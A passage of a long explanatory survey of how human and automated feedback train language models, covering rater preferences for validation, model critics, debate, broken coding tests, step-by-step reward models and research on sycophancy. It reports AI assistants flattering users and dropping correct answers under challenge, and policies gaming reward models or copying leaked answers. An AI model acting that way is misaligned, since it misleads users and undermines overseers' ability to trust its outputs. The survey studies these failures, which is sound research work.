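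Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how people respond to such endorsement. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum in which the community had sided against them. They then read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either validated them or did not.

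Participants rated the validating replies 9–15% higher in quality, reported 6–9% more trust in the chatbot and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Validation also made them more certain that they were right (by 25% in the live chats) and less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends (by 10%). Many described the validating chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but did not make it less persuasive.

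So users reward validation, and they can mistake it for impartiality. The experiments did not directly test whether users reward factual errors. In the imagined disputes, the community's verdict is a standard independent of the participant, but it comes from one forum and concerns manners. In the live chats, nobody established who was right, and some of the people the chatbot validated may have deserved it.

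The design also differs from RLHF in that each participant saw only one kind of reply, rather than choosing between a pair. The preference for validation is therefore a difference between the ratings of two groups. Every reply expressed either approval or disapproval, so participants may have been marking down criticism rather than marking up praise. Cheng and colleagues had considered neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval.

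Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when the prompt is their own. On a seven-point scale, validation raised the quality rating by 0.64 and 0.90 points in the two experiments with imagined disputes, but by only 0.46 points when people discussed their own disputes. This comparison is only a loose test of the conjecture and doesn't refute it, because the replies and the format also differed, and no strangers rated the live chats. The results do suggest that people will favour validation even when a researcher has just assigned them a role.

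### Critiques written by a model

If raters miss errors, a developer can give them help. OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out problems in other models' code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, had contractors plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers and describe each one, so that reviews could be checked against the descriptions. Other contractors, from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data, then reviewed the code without help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per answer. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did.

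The team also used answers with natural errors that a rater had already spotted, and on these contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. This figure itself measures approval, so the number of planted bugs caught is better evidence.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts often deleted its comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were more thorough than those of contractors working alone but contained more invented problems, though fewer than CriticGPT's own critiques.

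In another test, the team ran CriticGPT on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a reviewer reread the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. A second rater who looked at "flawless" answers without a critique found such a problem in 6% of them.

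The two percentages are not quite comparable. CriticGPT had picked out the suspicious answers in the first group, so that group was likely to have more problems, and a critique that sounds plausible but is wrong could also lower a rating. Still, the result suggests that answers with serious errors had entered the data as examples of perfect work under ordinary rating. It fits earlier experiments with summaries, in which model-written critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws, according to *FindTheFlaws* (2025).

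McAleese and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the assisted ratings, because of the cost. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training, but noted that it might not, because a critic can introduce consistent biases of its own, which harm training more than scattered human mistakes do.

### Debate in front of a judge

A critique helps only if the rater can tell whether it is right. Debate adds a second model that argues the other side. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, both with access to the story, argued for different answers over three rounds, and the judge then chose an answer. For comparison, a second group of judges could question a single adviser, which argued for the wrong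 answer half the time. A third group saw only the question and the two answers.

| What the judge had | Human judges | Best results with model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

People who judged a debate without having read the story were about as accurate as people in earlier work who had the text in front of them (89%). However, Khan and colleagues chose clearer questions, on which readers would probably score higher. Asking the debaters questions did not change the judges' accuracy. Judges did worst when a single adviser argued for the wrong answer, usually because they failed to draw out the passages that would have shown it was wrong.

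The team then varied how persuasive the models were, using best-of-N to select the draft arguments with the greatest predicted effect on the judge. The judges in this part were language models. They became less accurate as the single adviser became more persuasive, but more accurate as the debaters did, because persuasiveness helped debaters more when they argued for the truth than when they argued against it. In both cases the team selected arguments for the judge's approval, regardless of truth, and this improved accuracy only when an opponent could reply.

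This experiment selected among arguments rather than training the debaters, so heavier optimisation might change the result. It also relied on a tool that marked quotations as genuine when they matched the story word for word, and such a tool is seldom available for facts about the world. Khan and colleagues expect that without the tool, a debater on the wrong side could invent a different plot.

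Later experiments used claims that people already have opinions about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease. A debate raised their accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The two groups started ten points apart, which makes them harder to compare, and the improvement on related topics was too small to distinguish from chance.

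Debate can mislead people too. Khan and colleagues found that confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. When they kept only the judgements that people made with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and the judges were right on 94% of them. But *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that when researchers built debates to exploit known biases in human thinking, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. In debates like these, a developer who kept only the confident judgements would keep some of the least accurate ones.

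### When a language model does the judging

A rater who works from home can also paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its choice, and the developer cannot tell from the recorded click. Attention checks like the one Hosking and colleagues used, which present a text that belongs to another question, would not catch this, because a chatbot easily detects the mismatch.

Copying a language model's answers does not always make a rater's judgements worse. In the story experiment, people beat language models under every condition. But in the COVID-19 study, language models that imitated particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy after a debate, against 70.1% for the human judges. A rater with little knowledge of a subject, or little patience, might well become more accurate by copying.

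The larger problem is that raters who copy the same chatbot no longer make independent mistakes. If three raters are each right 76% of the time and work separately, any two of them agree 64% of the time, and their majority vote is right 85% of the time. If all three copy a chatbot that is also right 76% of the time, they always agree, but their majority vote is right only 76% of the time. A developer who monitors agreement would conclude that the raters had improved, even though their majority vote had become less accurate.

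Language models also have biases of their own. Khan and colleagues found that the order and length of the arguments strongly influenced their model judges, so they had to run each debate twice, with the order swapped, and limit the number of words. If raters who consult a chatbot passed on such biases, the policy would learn them as if they were human preferences. If the chatbot were a version of the policy being trained, training would reward the policy for biases it already has.

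Some developers openly replace people's scores with a model's. UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers for preference training, uses scores from GPT-4. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes a check of several preference collections, in which researchers used a separate reward model to score the preferred and rejected answers in each pair. The reward model's scores often conflicted with the recorded preferences in UltraFeedback, and also in HelpSteer, where the preferred answer was chosen by averaging several scores. Agreement was better on programming tasks, possibly because a missing feature or a syntax error is easy to spot. The conflicts don't show which judgment was right, because the reward model can also be wrong. But a policy trained on one of these collections would learn, on many prompts, to prefer an answer that another reasonable judge would reject.

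### Written tests make mistakes too

Code seems easier to check than other answers, because a developer can run it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model receives the existing code and a description of a fault, and writes a fix. The fix is accepted if the changed code passes tests that the model never sees. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before it was added to the set.

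In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in the tests, the problem description or both in 82 of them (59.4%). The auditors chose problems that models often failed, so this rate does not apply to the whole set, but the 82 faulty problems mean that at least 16% of the 500 are faulty.

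Most of the faults led the tests to reject correct work. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail the description never mentioned. For instance, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a fix that did the same job under another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features nobody had asked for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

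GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model mentioned in its written reasoning the software release that had introduced it. The model had apparently seen the project's later history in training. The tests therefore measured knowledge of what the original programmers had done rather than the ability to repair the fault.

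OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 broken. Five engineers per task, working in parallel, judged 249 broken. Neither review covered tasks the filter had not flagged, so the true number could be higher.

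The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that check too little and let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. This fault is hard to notice because nothing visibly goes wrong when a bad solution passes.

Both audits concern evaluations, but developers also use similar tests as rewards in training. A test that is too strict gives a correct solution no reward. If every attempt fails, the policy learns nothing from that problem, and if a few attempts happen to match the hidden detail, it learns to guess such details. A test that checks too little gives full reward to an incomplete fix, so training makes incomplete fixes more common. A faulty test also makes the same mistake every time it runs, whereas different human raters may make different mistakes, and enough of them can outvote a careless one.

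## Training experiments in which human checking raised accuracy

Raters can check a summary by reading the original text, so this is one of the easier tasks for training a language model with human feedback. OpenAI chose summarising for one of the first large experiments.

### Summaries that raters could compare with the original

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Hired raters read a post and two summaries of it and chose the better summary. The published dataset contains 64,832 of these comparisons. The team trained a reward model on the raters' choices, then used it to train a policy with reinforcement learning.

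In an earlier project, raters approved of summaries that the researchers considered poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave their raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly told them how they were doing. The raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

Training on human feedback clearly raised raters' approval. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained this way to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time. A model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the authors' summaries was preferred 43% of the time. The trained policies wrote longer summaries, but this explains only part of their advantage, since the 6.7-billion-parameter policy still won about 65% of comparisons even after an adjustment for length.

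The team measured accuracy by asking raters to score, from 1 to 7, how well the post supported the statements in each summary. Policies trained on feedback scored higher than policies trained by imitation, although their largest improvement was in how much of the post they covered. The reward had no separate term for accuracy, so the raters' overall choices between summaries seem to have partly reflected it. However, the accuracy scores also came from raters, who may judge a summary's facts more leniently when they like the summary.

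A test of the reward model avoids this problem. The team reversed the roles of the people in a summary, which would turn "she lent her brother money" into "her brother lent her money". The larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. It was less reliable on edits that improved a summary by shortening it. People preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Training against this reward model therefore gives a policy some incentive to pad its summaries.

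### Answers with sources attached

Questions about the world don't come with a text to check the answers against, so in *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had the model supply one. They gave GPT-3 a text-only browser to search the web, follow links and quote passages, and required it to quote at least one passage before answering. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

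Raters compared two answers to the same question, each with its quoted passages. They considered factual accuracy, coherence and usefulness, but only their overall verdict went into training. Nakano and colleagues argue that judging whether a passage supports a claim is much easier than judging whether the claim is true, and that raters agree more often on the first question.

The policy first learned to use the browser by imitating about 6,000 human demonstrations. The team then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons and used it both for reinforcement learning and to select the best of 64 sampled answers. Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the imitation-only policy 68% of the time, and preferred the reinforcement learning policy's answers to the same baseline 58% of the time. Combining the two methods brought little further benefit, possibly because most of the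 comparisons came from imitation and best-of-N policies, so the reward model was trained on fewer answers like those that reinforcement learning produced.

As an independent measure of accuracy, the team used TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. The best-of-64 system's answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time. Both figures were higher than GPT-3's but lower than people's. When the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3's answer was seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT's was that you might cut yourself.

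WebGPT and GPT-3 differed in more than human feedback. WebGPT could look things up and had learned by imitating people who did so carefully, and either advantage could have raised its score without training on human comparisons of answers. People also graded WebGPT's answers, while GPT-3's were scored with an automatic metric. The experiment shows that browsing, imitation and feedback on checkable answers together improved accuracy, but not how much the feedback contributed.

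Nakano and colleagues also warn that training a policy to cite sources can reward it for picking passages that raters will find convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They suggest debate as a remedy. WebGPT once cited unreliable pages to support the claim that thinking can make a wish come true. It also usually accepted whatever a question assumed. Someone who asked why Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity might have received a well-sourced account of relativity, with no mention that he won for his work on the photoelectric effect.

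DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), used software that let the model quote only text that appeared word for word in a retrieved document, so raters didn't have to look for altered quotations. They judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. An answer could pass both tests and still be false, for example if it quoted a web page that wrongly said Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity.

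### InstructGPT and requests of every kind

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning on raters' comparisons of answers to customers' prompts. Raters found its outputs more appropriate than GPT-3's and better at following explicit constraints in the request. A version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, according to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026).

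Most of these results measure approval. OpenAI also tested truthfulness, and it counted made-up facts in tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on both. A careful reader can find a made-up fact in such a task, like an error in a Reddit summary, by comparing the answer with the text. Open questions come with no text to check against, so a model that makes up fewer facts when given a text won't necessarily make up fewer when answering open questions.

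WebGPT and InstructGPT are now historical systems. Developers still collect comparisons, but for mathematics and programming they increasingly use rewards based on checking the answer itself. A 2023 experiment showed how much checking only the final answer can miss.

### Checking a solution line by line

A model can reach the right answer to a mathematical problem by faulty reasoning, for instance when two mistakes cancel out. *Outcome supervision*, which is feedback on the final answer only, then reinforces both mistakes. *Process supervision* is feedback on each step of the solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on MATH, a collection of difficult problems with known answers.

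They first trained a version of GPT-4 to write each step on its own line. One of their problems asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5, where tripling the numerator and subtracting 7 gives the denominator. With $x$ as the numerator, the solution runs

1. The denominator is $3x - 7$.
2. So $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$.
3. So $5x = 2(3x-7)$.
4. So $5x = 6x - 14$.
5. So $x = 14$.

Raters marked each line as positive (correct and reasonable), negative (wrong or unreasonable) or neutral (doubtful, such as a valid step that led nowhere useful). The team's screenshot of the rating form shows the correct final answer next to the problem, so raters could tell whether a solution had gone wrong before looking for the mistake. If the fourth line had read $5x = 6x - 7$ and the fifth $x = 7$, a rater would have marked the first three lines positive and the fourth negative. The fifth line would not have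 counted, because the team used labels only up to the first mistake.

The training set contained about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers didn't want to pay raters to find obvious mistakes, so they mostly showed them solutions that reached a wrong answer but earned a high score from the current reward model. Each of these contained at least one error that the reward model had missed. The team retrained the reward model several times along the way so that they could select later solutions that fooled the newer version.

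The finished reward model estimates the probability $p_i$ that each line is correct. The score of a whole solution with $n$ lines is the product

$$s = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

If the model gives every line of the correct solution a probability of 0.99 (these figures are invented), the solution's score, which is the product of those probabilities, is about 0.95. If it gives the faulty fourth line 0.05 and the other lines 0.99, the score falls to about 0.05, so one bad step is enough to give a solution a low score. The score also falls as the number of lines grows. At 0.98 per line, five lines score 0.90 and twenty score 0.67, so the rule favours short solutions when every step looks equally sound.

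For comparison, the team trained a second reward model to predict only whether a solution would reach the right final answer. A program supplied the labels at little cost, so the team could train this model on about ten times as many solutions. Each reward model then chose among GPT-4's solutions to the same new problems. A program checked the final answer of each chosen solution, so the accuracy measure didn't depend on any rater's opinion.

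The solutions that the step-by-step model chose were right on 78.2% of 500 test problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts its advantage over the final-answer model at about 8%. The advantage grew as the models had more solutions to choose from. Lightman and colleagues also tried recent exam questions that GPT-4 could not have seen in training, with 100 solutions to each. Majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, served as a further comparison:

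| Exam | Majority vote | Final-answer model | Step-by-step model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

On the three AP exams, the final-answer model did worse than simply counting votes. The step-by-step model did best on every exam.

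The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so this comparison was not entirely fair. The team therefore ran a smaller one in which the large step-by-step model replaced the human raters and labelled identical sets of solutions in different ways. Step labels again gave the best results at every amount of data. The large model's labels for whole solutions came second, and checks of the final answer came last, probably because the large model rejected some solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. Using the same method, the team found that convincing wrong solutions were about 2.6 times as useful per label as a random sample.

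Lightman and colleagues note that an earlier comparison on primary-school mathematics found similar accuracy for process and outcome supervision. Their own study used a stronger model, harder problems and far more human labels, any of which could explain why process supervision did better there.

### Selecting a solution is not the same as training on it

Lightman and colleagues used the step-by-step reward model's scores only to choose among solutions that GPT-4 had already written, not to train GPT-4. Choosing the highest-scoring of N solutions, known as best-of-N, can make any particular solution at most N times more likely to appear. Suppose GPT-4 would write a certain strange solution once in ten million attempts, and the reward model would wrongly give it a high score. Best-of-1,000 would then return that solution at most once in ten thousand times. Reinforcement learning has no such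 limit, because once the policy has found the strange solution and received a high score for it, further training can make it common.

*VeriGate* (2026) cites cases where policies trained directly on step-level scores learned to exploit flaws in the reward model without reasoning any better. The 78.2% result therefore shows that raters' line-by-line labels can identify correct solutions, but not that a policy trained on those labels would write correct solutions as often.

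The absolute figure is also out of date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *LANPO* that a 14-billion-parameter model solved 91% of MATH problems at the first attempt after ordinary reinforcement learning with a score for each solution. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that, in earlier tests, step-level reward models often failed on problems harder than MATH and did worse than language models simply prompted to criticise each step.

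### From human labels to automatic checks

Few developers can pay for 800,000 human labels. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes how researchers first replaced them with *rollouts*, in which a model finishes the same partial solution many times and a program counts how often it reaches the known answer. If 14 of 16 attempts succeed when continuing after line three, but only 2 of 16 succeed after line four, line four probably contains the mistake. Later reward models generate a written explanation before scoring a step, which also gives the policy information about what went wrong.

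Rollouts need a known answer and provide little information about whether a step rests on good evidence. *PRO-Step* trains a reward model for systems that look up documents while they reason, and the model checks whether each step is logical and supported by the retrieved text. WebGPT's raters made similar checks, but did not judge every step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned reward model with a program that checks each step against fixed rules about its inputs and outputs. A policy has fewer ways to exploit such a program, but a step can satisfy the rules and still be the wrong one to take.

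In these designs, people judge fewer individual answers and write more of the standards that answers must meet. For code, the standard is usually a set of tests. For medicine, law or other subjects where many answers can be good, an expert can write a *rubric*, which lists what an answer should contain, and a language model can check each item. A rubric for the Einstein question might award points for naming the photoelectric effect and deduct them for accepting the false premise. A warm answer that praised relativity would score badly even if the user liked it.

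The expert has time to consult sources when writing the rubric, which then applies to every answer the policy writes. Mistakes in the rubric therefore affect every answer too. If the expert forgot an item, no answer earns credit for including it, much as the overly strict tests in SWE-bench rejected correct code. The language model that grades the answers can also accept a vague sentence as proof that an answer covers a point.

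### Written corrections

A score only marks an answer as failed, while a written correction can also give the policy the reason. If a solution contains the line $5x = 6x - 7$, "you didn't multiply the 7 by 2" is more useful than a zero. Tayal and colleagues distinguish corrections that improve a single answer from those developers use to change the model permanently. A chatbot can respond to the first kind in one conversation and repeat the mistake in the next.

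*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes an early method for making the improvement permanent. A model received written feedback on its answer and produced several revisions. The researchers kept the revision that best followed the feedback and trained the model to produce it directly from the original request. The method depends on the model understanding the feedback. When asked to remove offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model succeeded 38.5% of the time and the smallest 1%.

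Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, combined written feedback with reinforcement learning. Their policy answers a question, receives a critique and tries again. They found that simply rewarding both attempts mostly taught the policy to use critiques, with little improvement in its first answers. Users, however, want the first answer to be right. The team therefore tested two methods that improve it:

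- In *self-distillation*, training makes good second answers more likely as responses to the original question, without the critique.
- In *feedback modelling*, the policy also learns to predict the critique of its own answer.

Self-distillation needed a different reward from the standard method, which compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the critique works well, nearly all the second answers are right. With eight answers that each have a 95% chance of being right, all eight are right 66% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from them because their scores are equal. Song and colleagues instead subtracted the average score of the first answers, so a correct second answer still received a positive reward if the first answers were often wrong.

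The learner was a model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often its first answers were correct when it had no critique to read:

| Test | Before training | Score only | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
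| AIME 2024 (competition problems) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

The benefit was large on the puzzles, where the training questions closely resembled the test questions, and modest in mathematics, where they differed more. Self-distillation did worse when the team replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct, so the content of the critiques mattered.

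A model with 235 billion parameters wrote those critiques in place of human raters. Its critiques probably contained much knowledge that the smaller model being trained lacked, so part of the improvement may come from passing on that knowledge. Human experts might also pass on knowledge in their own fields, but their critiques would cost more, and the experiment doesn't show how much human mistakes would harm training. Song and colleagues also report better creative writing, but they measured it with a language model's ratings, which are a form of approval.

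### When the correction gives away the answer

Li and colleagues found that a policy can be given too much help in training. They tried including the correct answer to a training problem in the prompt while the policy attempted that problem. Training accuracy rose quickly, which on its own would have suggested that the method worked very well, but accuracy on new problems was no better than after ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy had learned to copy the answer from the prompt, and the test prompts did not include one.

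Song and colleagues' critiques could also have revealed answers, but their self-distillation rewards the policy for producing the improved answer without the critique in its input. This may explain why their gains carried over to new questions. A policy can still memorise answers to its training questions, so only a test on new problems can show whether it has learned to solve such problems.

Li and colleagues' own remedy was to withhold the answer. The policy reviewed its earlier attempt at a problem for mistakes, with no indication of whether the attempt was correct. In a second version, it was given short summaries of lessons from similar problems. Complete solutions to other problems had not helped, because the policy tended to answer directly without using them.

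Across four mathematics tests, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 62.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. When tested without either aid, it averaged 64.0% if it had reread its own attempts during training, 64.9% if it had used the summaries, and only 62.9% if it had used both. These gains are much smaller than one would have expected from the leaked answers.

### Why judgements go out of date

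A reward that predicts people's choices well at the start of training can become useless later, even if the reward itself stays the same. Stiennon and colleagues give an example with ROUGE, which scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with one that a person wrote. When two summaries came from imitation-trained models, ROUGE scored the one raters preferred higher about 57% of the time. When both came from a policy trained on human feedback, it did no better than chance. The better policy's summaries probably differed in ways that counting shared words can't capture.

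Learned reward models have the same problem with human raters as with simulated ones, such as the one Gao and colleagues used. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised a policy very hard against one of their reward models, human raters liked the summaries less and less, until the reward model was giving higher scores to worse summaries.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, studied how a reward loses accuracy during training and how updating it can help. Their policy proposes changes to the way small language models learn, such as a different optimiser. Testing one proposal can take many hours on expensive chips, so a second model predicts the result from records of 100 earlier experiments, and its prediction serves as the reward. These records stayed fixed in one version, while in the other the team paused training after steps 16, 40 and 64,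 tested about 30 to 40 of the proposals with the highest predicted rewards each time, and added the results to the records.

To check the predictions, the team also tested four proposals in each of 60 situations that the policy had not trained on. They calculated *sign agreement*, which is how often the predictor correctly placed a proposal above or below the average of its group:

| Training step | Fixed records | Updated records |
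|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 128 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

By step 64, the fixed predictor was barely better than guessing, and by step 128 it was worse. The updated predictor declined only slightly. Updating can't explain the gap between 0.78 and 0.68 at step 16, because both versions were still using the same 100 records. Small differences elsewhere in the table therefore deserve little weight.

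The two policies also wrote increasingly different proposals, which could have made one policy's proposals easier to judge. Lin and colleagues therefore scored the same proposals with both sets of records. At step 64, scores based on the original records ranked pairs of proposals correctly 49% of the time, compared with 64% for the updated records.

One type of proposal changed how much text a small model called NanoChat processed before each adjustment. The original records contained no example of this change, and the predictor wrongly predicted that it would help. When the records stayed fixed, the change grew from about 30% of the policy's proposals for NanoChat to 79% by step 64. In the version with updates, the team tested seven such proposals at the first update, and five made the model worse. The predictor then penalised the change, and its share of proposals fell to 8%.

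Testing the highest-rated proposals led to clearly better final proposals than testing a random selection. Lightman and colleagues had found a similar benefit from showing raters wrong solutions that looked convincing. In both cases, the most useful new information was about outputs that the reward model overrated, which training would otherwise soon make more common.

Lin and colleagues updated their predictor with measured results rather than human ratings. This remedy is stronger than a new round of comparisons because measurements, unlike new ratings, can correct a mistake that the raters share, like the one with the robot hand.

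### What the successful designs share

In each successful design, the judge had something specific to check the output against. Stiennon's raters had the original post, WebGPT's had quoted passages, and Lightman's had the previous line and the correct final answer. Having something to check against matters more than whether the judge is a person. The automatic checks in later experiments work for the same reason, and they fail when the answer key or test is wrong.

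The best designs also made errors easier to locate. A rater who marks the fourth line of a solution as wrong gives the reward model more information than one who rejects the whole solution, and a critique that explains the mistake gives more still. Developers made further gains by having people check outputs that the reward model had wrongly scored highly. They also measured accuracy on new problems, using a standard that the policy could not influence. Li and colleagues used such a test and found that their strong training results did not reflect real accuracy.

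These gains are weaker evidence for reinforcement learning on human approval itself than their size suggests. WebGPT's best system and Lightman's both chose among answers already generated. Song, Li and Lin trained their policies, but their rewards for puzzles, mathematics and experiments came from known answers or predictions based on measured results. Stiennon used reinforcement learning to train policies on human comparisons, but the same kind of raters judged their accuracy. InstructGPT comes closest to a direct test because OpenAI trained it on raters' preferences and then measured its truthfulness separately, but it also learned from human demonstrations.

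## Training experiments in which approval rose without accuracy

In most chatbot conversations, raters have no source text, quoted passage or answer key to check. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants trained partly on human judgements: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Newer models have replaced all five, but the researchers worked at Anthropic, so they could also examine the reward model used to train Claude 2, which outsiders cannot do.

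### Assistants that followed the user

The team asked each assistant to comment on a maths solution, an argument or a poem, then repeated the request with an added sentence such as "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". The added sentence often changed the assistant's assessment. One argument was that the Sun looks white from space because sunlight is a mix of all visible colours. Claude 2 praised it as strong science when the user said they liked it, but said it rested on a flawed premise when the user said they disliked it.

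The assistants also backed down when challenged. After each factual answer, the team replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions and changed its answer on 86%. GPT-4 changed its answer least often, on 32% of questions. The assistants abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, and Claude 1.3's accuracy fell by 27%. Their stated confidence hardly changed. GPT-4 reported an average confidence of 98.9% in both its first and second answers.

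Accuracy also fell when users suggested a wrong answer but added that they were "really not sure". Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%, while GPT-4's fell least. In a fourth test, users asked for an analysis of a famous poem and named the wrong poet. The assistants could name the right poet when asked directly, yet they frequently repeated the user's mistake. Claude 2, for example, correctly named John Donne as the author of "Song", but discussed the poem as Sylvia Plath's work when the user attributed it to her.

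These tests show that the assistants were sycophantic, but not why. All five had been trained with human feedback, and the team had no otherwise identical assistants trained without it to compare them with.

### What the raters had rewarded

To see whether raters had encouraged the behaviour, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic collection of conversations with raters' choices. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The team then fitted a formula that predicts the rater's choice:

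$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\alpha_1\phi_1 + \alpha_2\phi_2 + \dots + \alpha_{23}\phi_{23}\right)$$

Each $\phi$ is 1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each $\alpha$ measures how much raters favour that feature. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices the team had held back, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

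Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured truthful responses, other things being equal. No single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. In the Bradley-Terry model, that is a reward gap of 0.24. A preference too weak to notice in any one comparison can still matter under heavy training. With a gap of 0.24 in favour of agreement, a policy that originally agrees with a false belief 40% of the time would agree 46% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 58% at $\beta = 3$.

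However, a response can also match a user's beliefs because the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) separates valid claims from invalid ones in HH-RLHF and two other collections. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs were tied, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The pressure towards agreement also varied with the subject and how the raters worked. So part of the apparent reward for flattery in the formula is a reward for agreeing with people who are right.

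### Optimising against Claude 2's reward model

Raters' choices affect a policy only through the reward model, so Sharma and colleagues next tested the reward model for Claude 2. It was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. They used it for best-of-N sampling, picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful.

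This best-of-N selection made the responses more accurate. They followed users' wrong suggestions less often and repeated fewer wrong attributions of poems. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, which used the same reward model, misattributions became more common, and comments on arguments leaned further towards the user's opinion. The two methods started from different policies and used different prompts, and in theory the effect of a reward depends on how reward and sycophancy covary among the responses that a policy writes.

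The team also tried inserting a short exchange before the reward model scored a response, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Best-of-N then consistently selected less sycophantic responses. The reward model could evidently distinguish some sycophantic responses from truthful ones, but penalised them less without the exchange.

### Well-written agreement against a plain correction

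In a harder test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They prompted a model to agree convincingly and selected the best of 4,096 responses. They then used Claude 2's reward model to compare that response with two kinds of correction.

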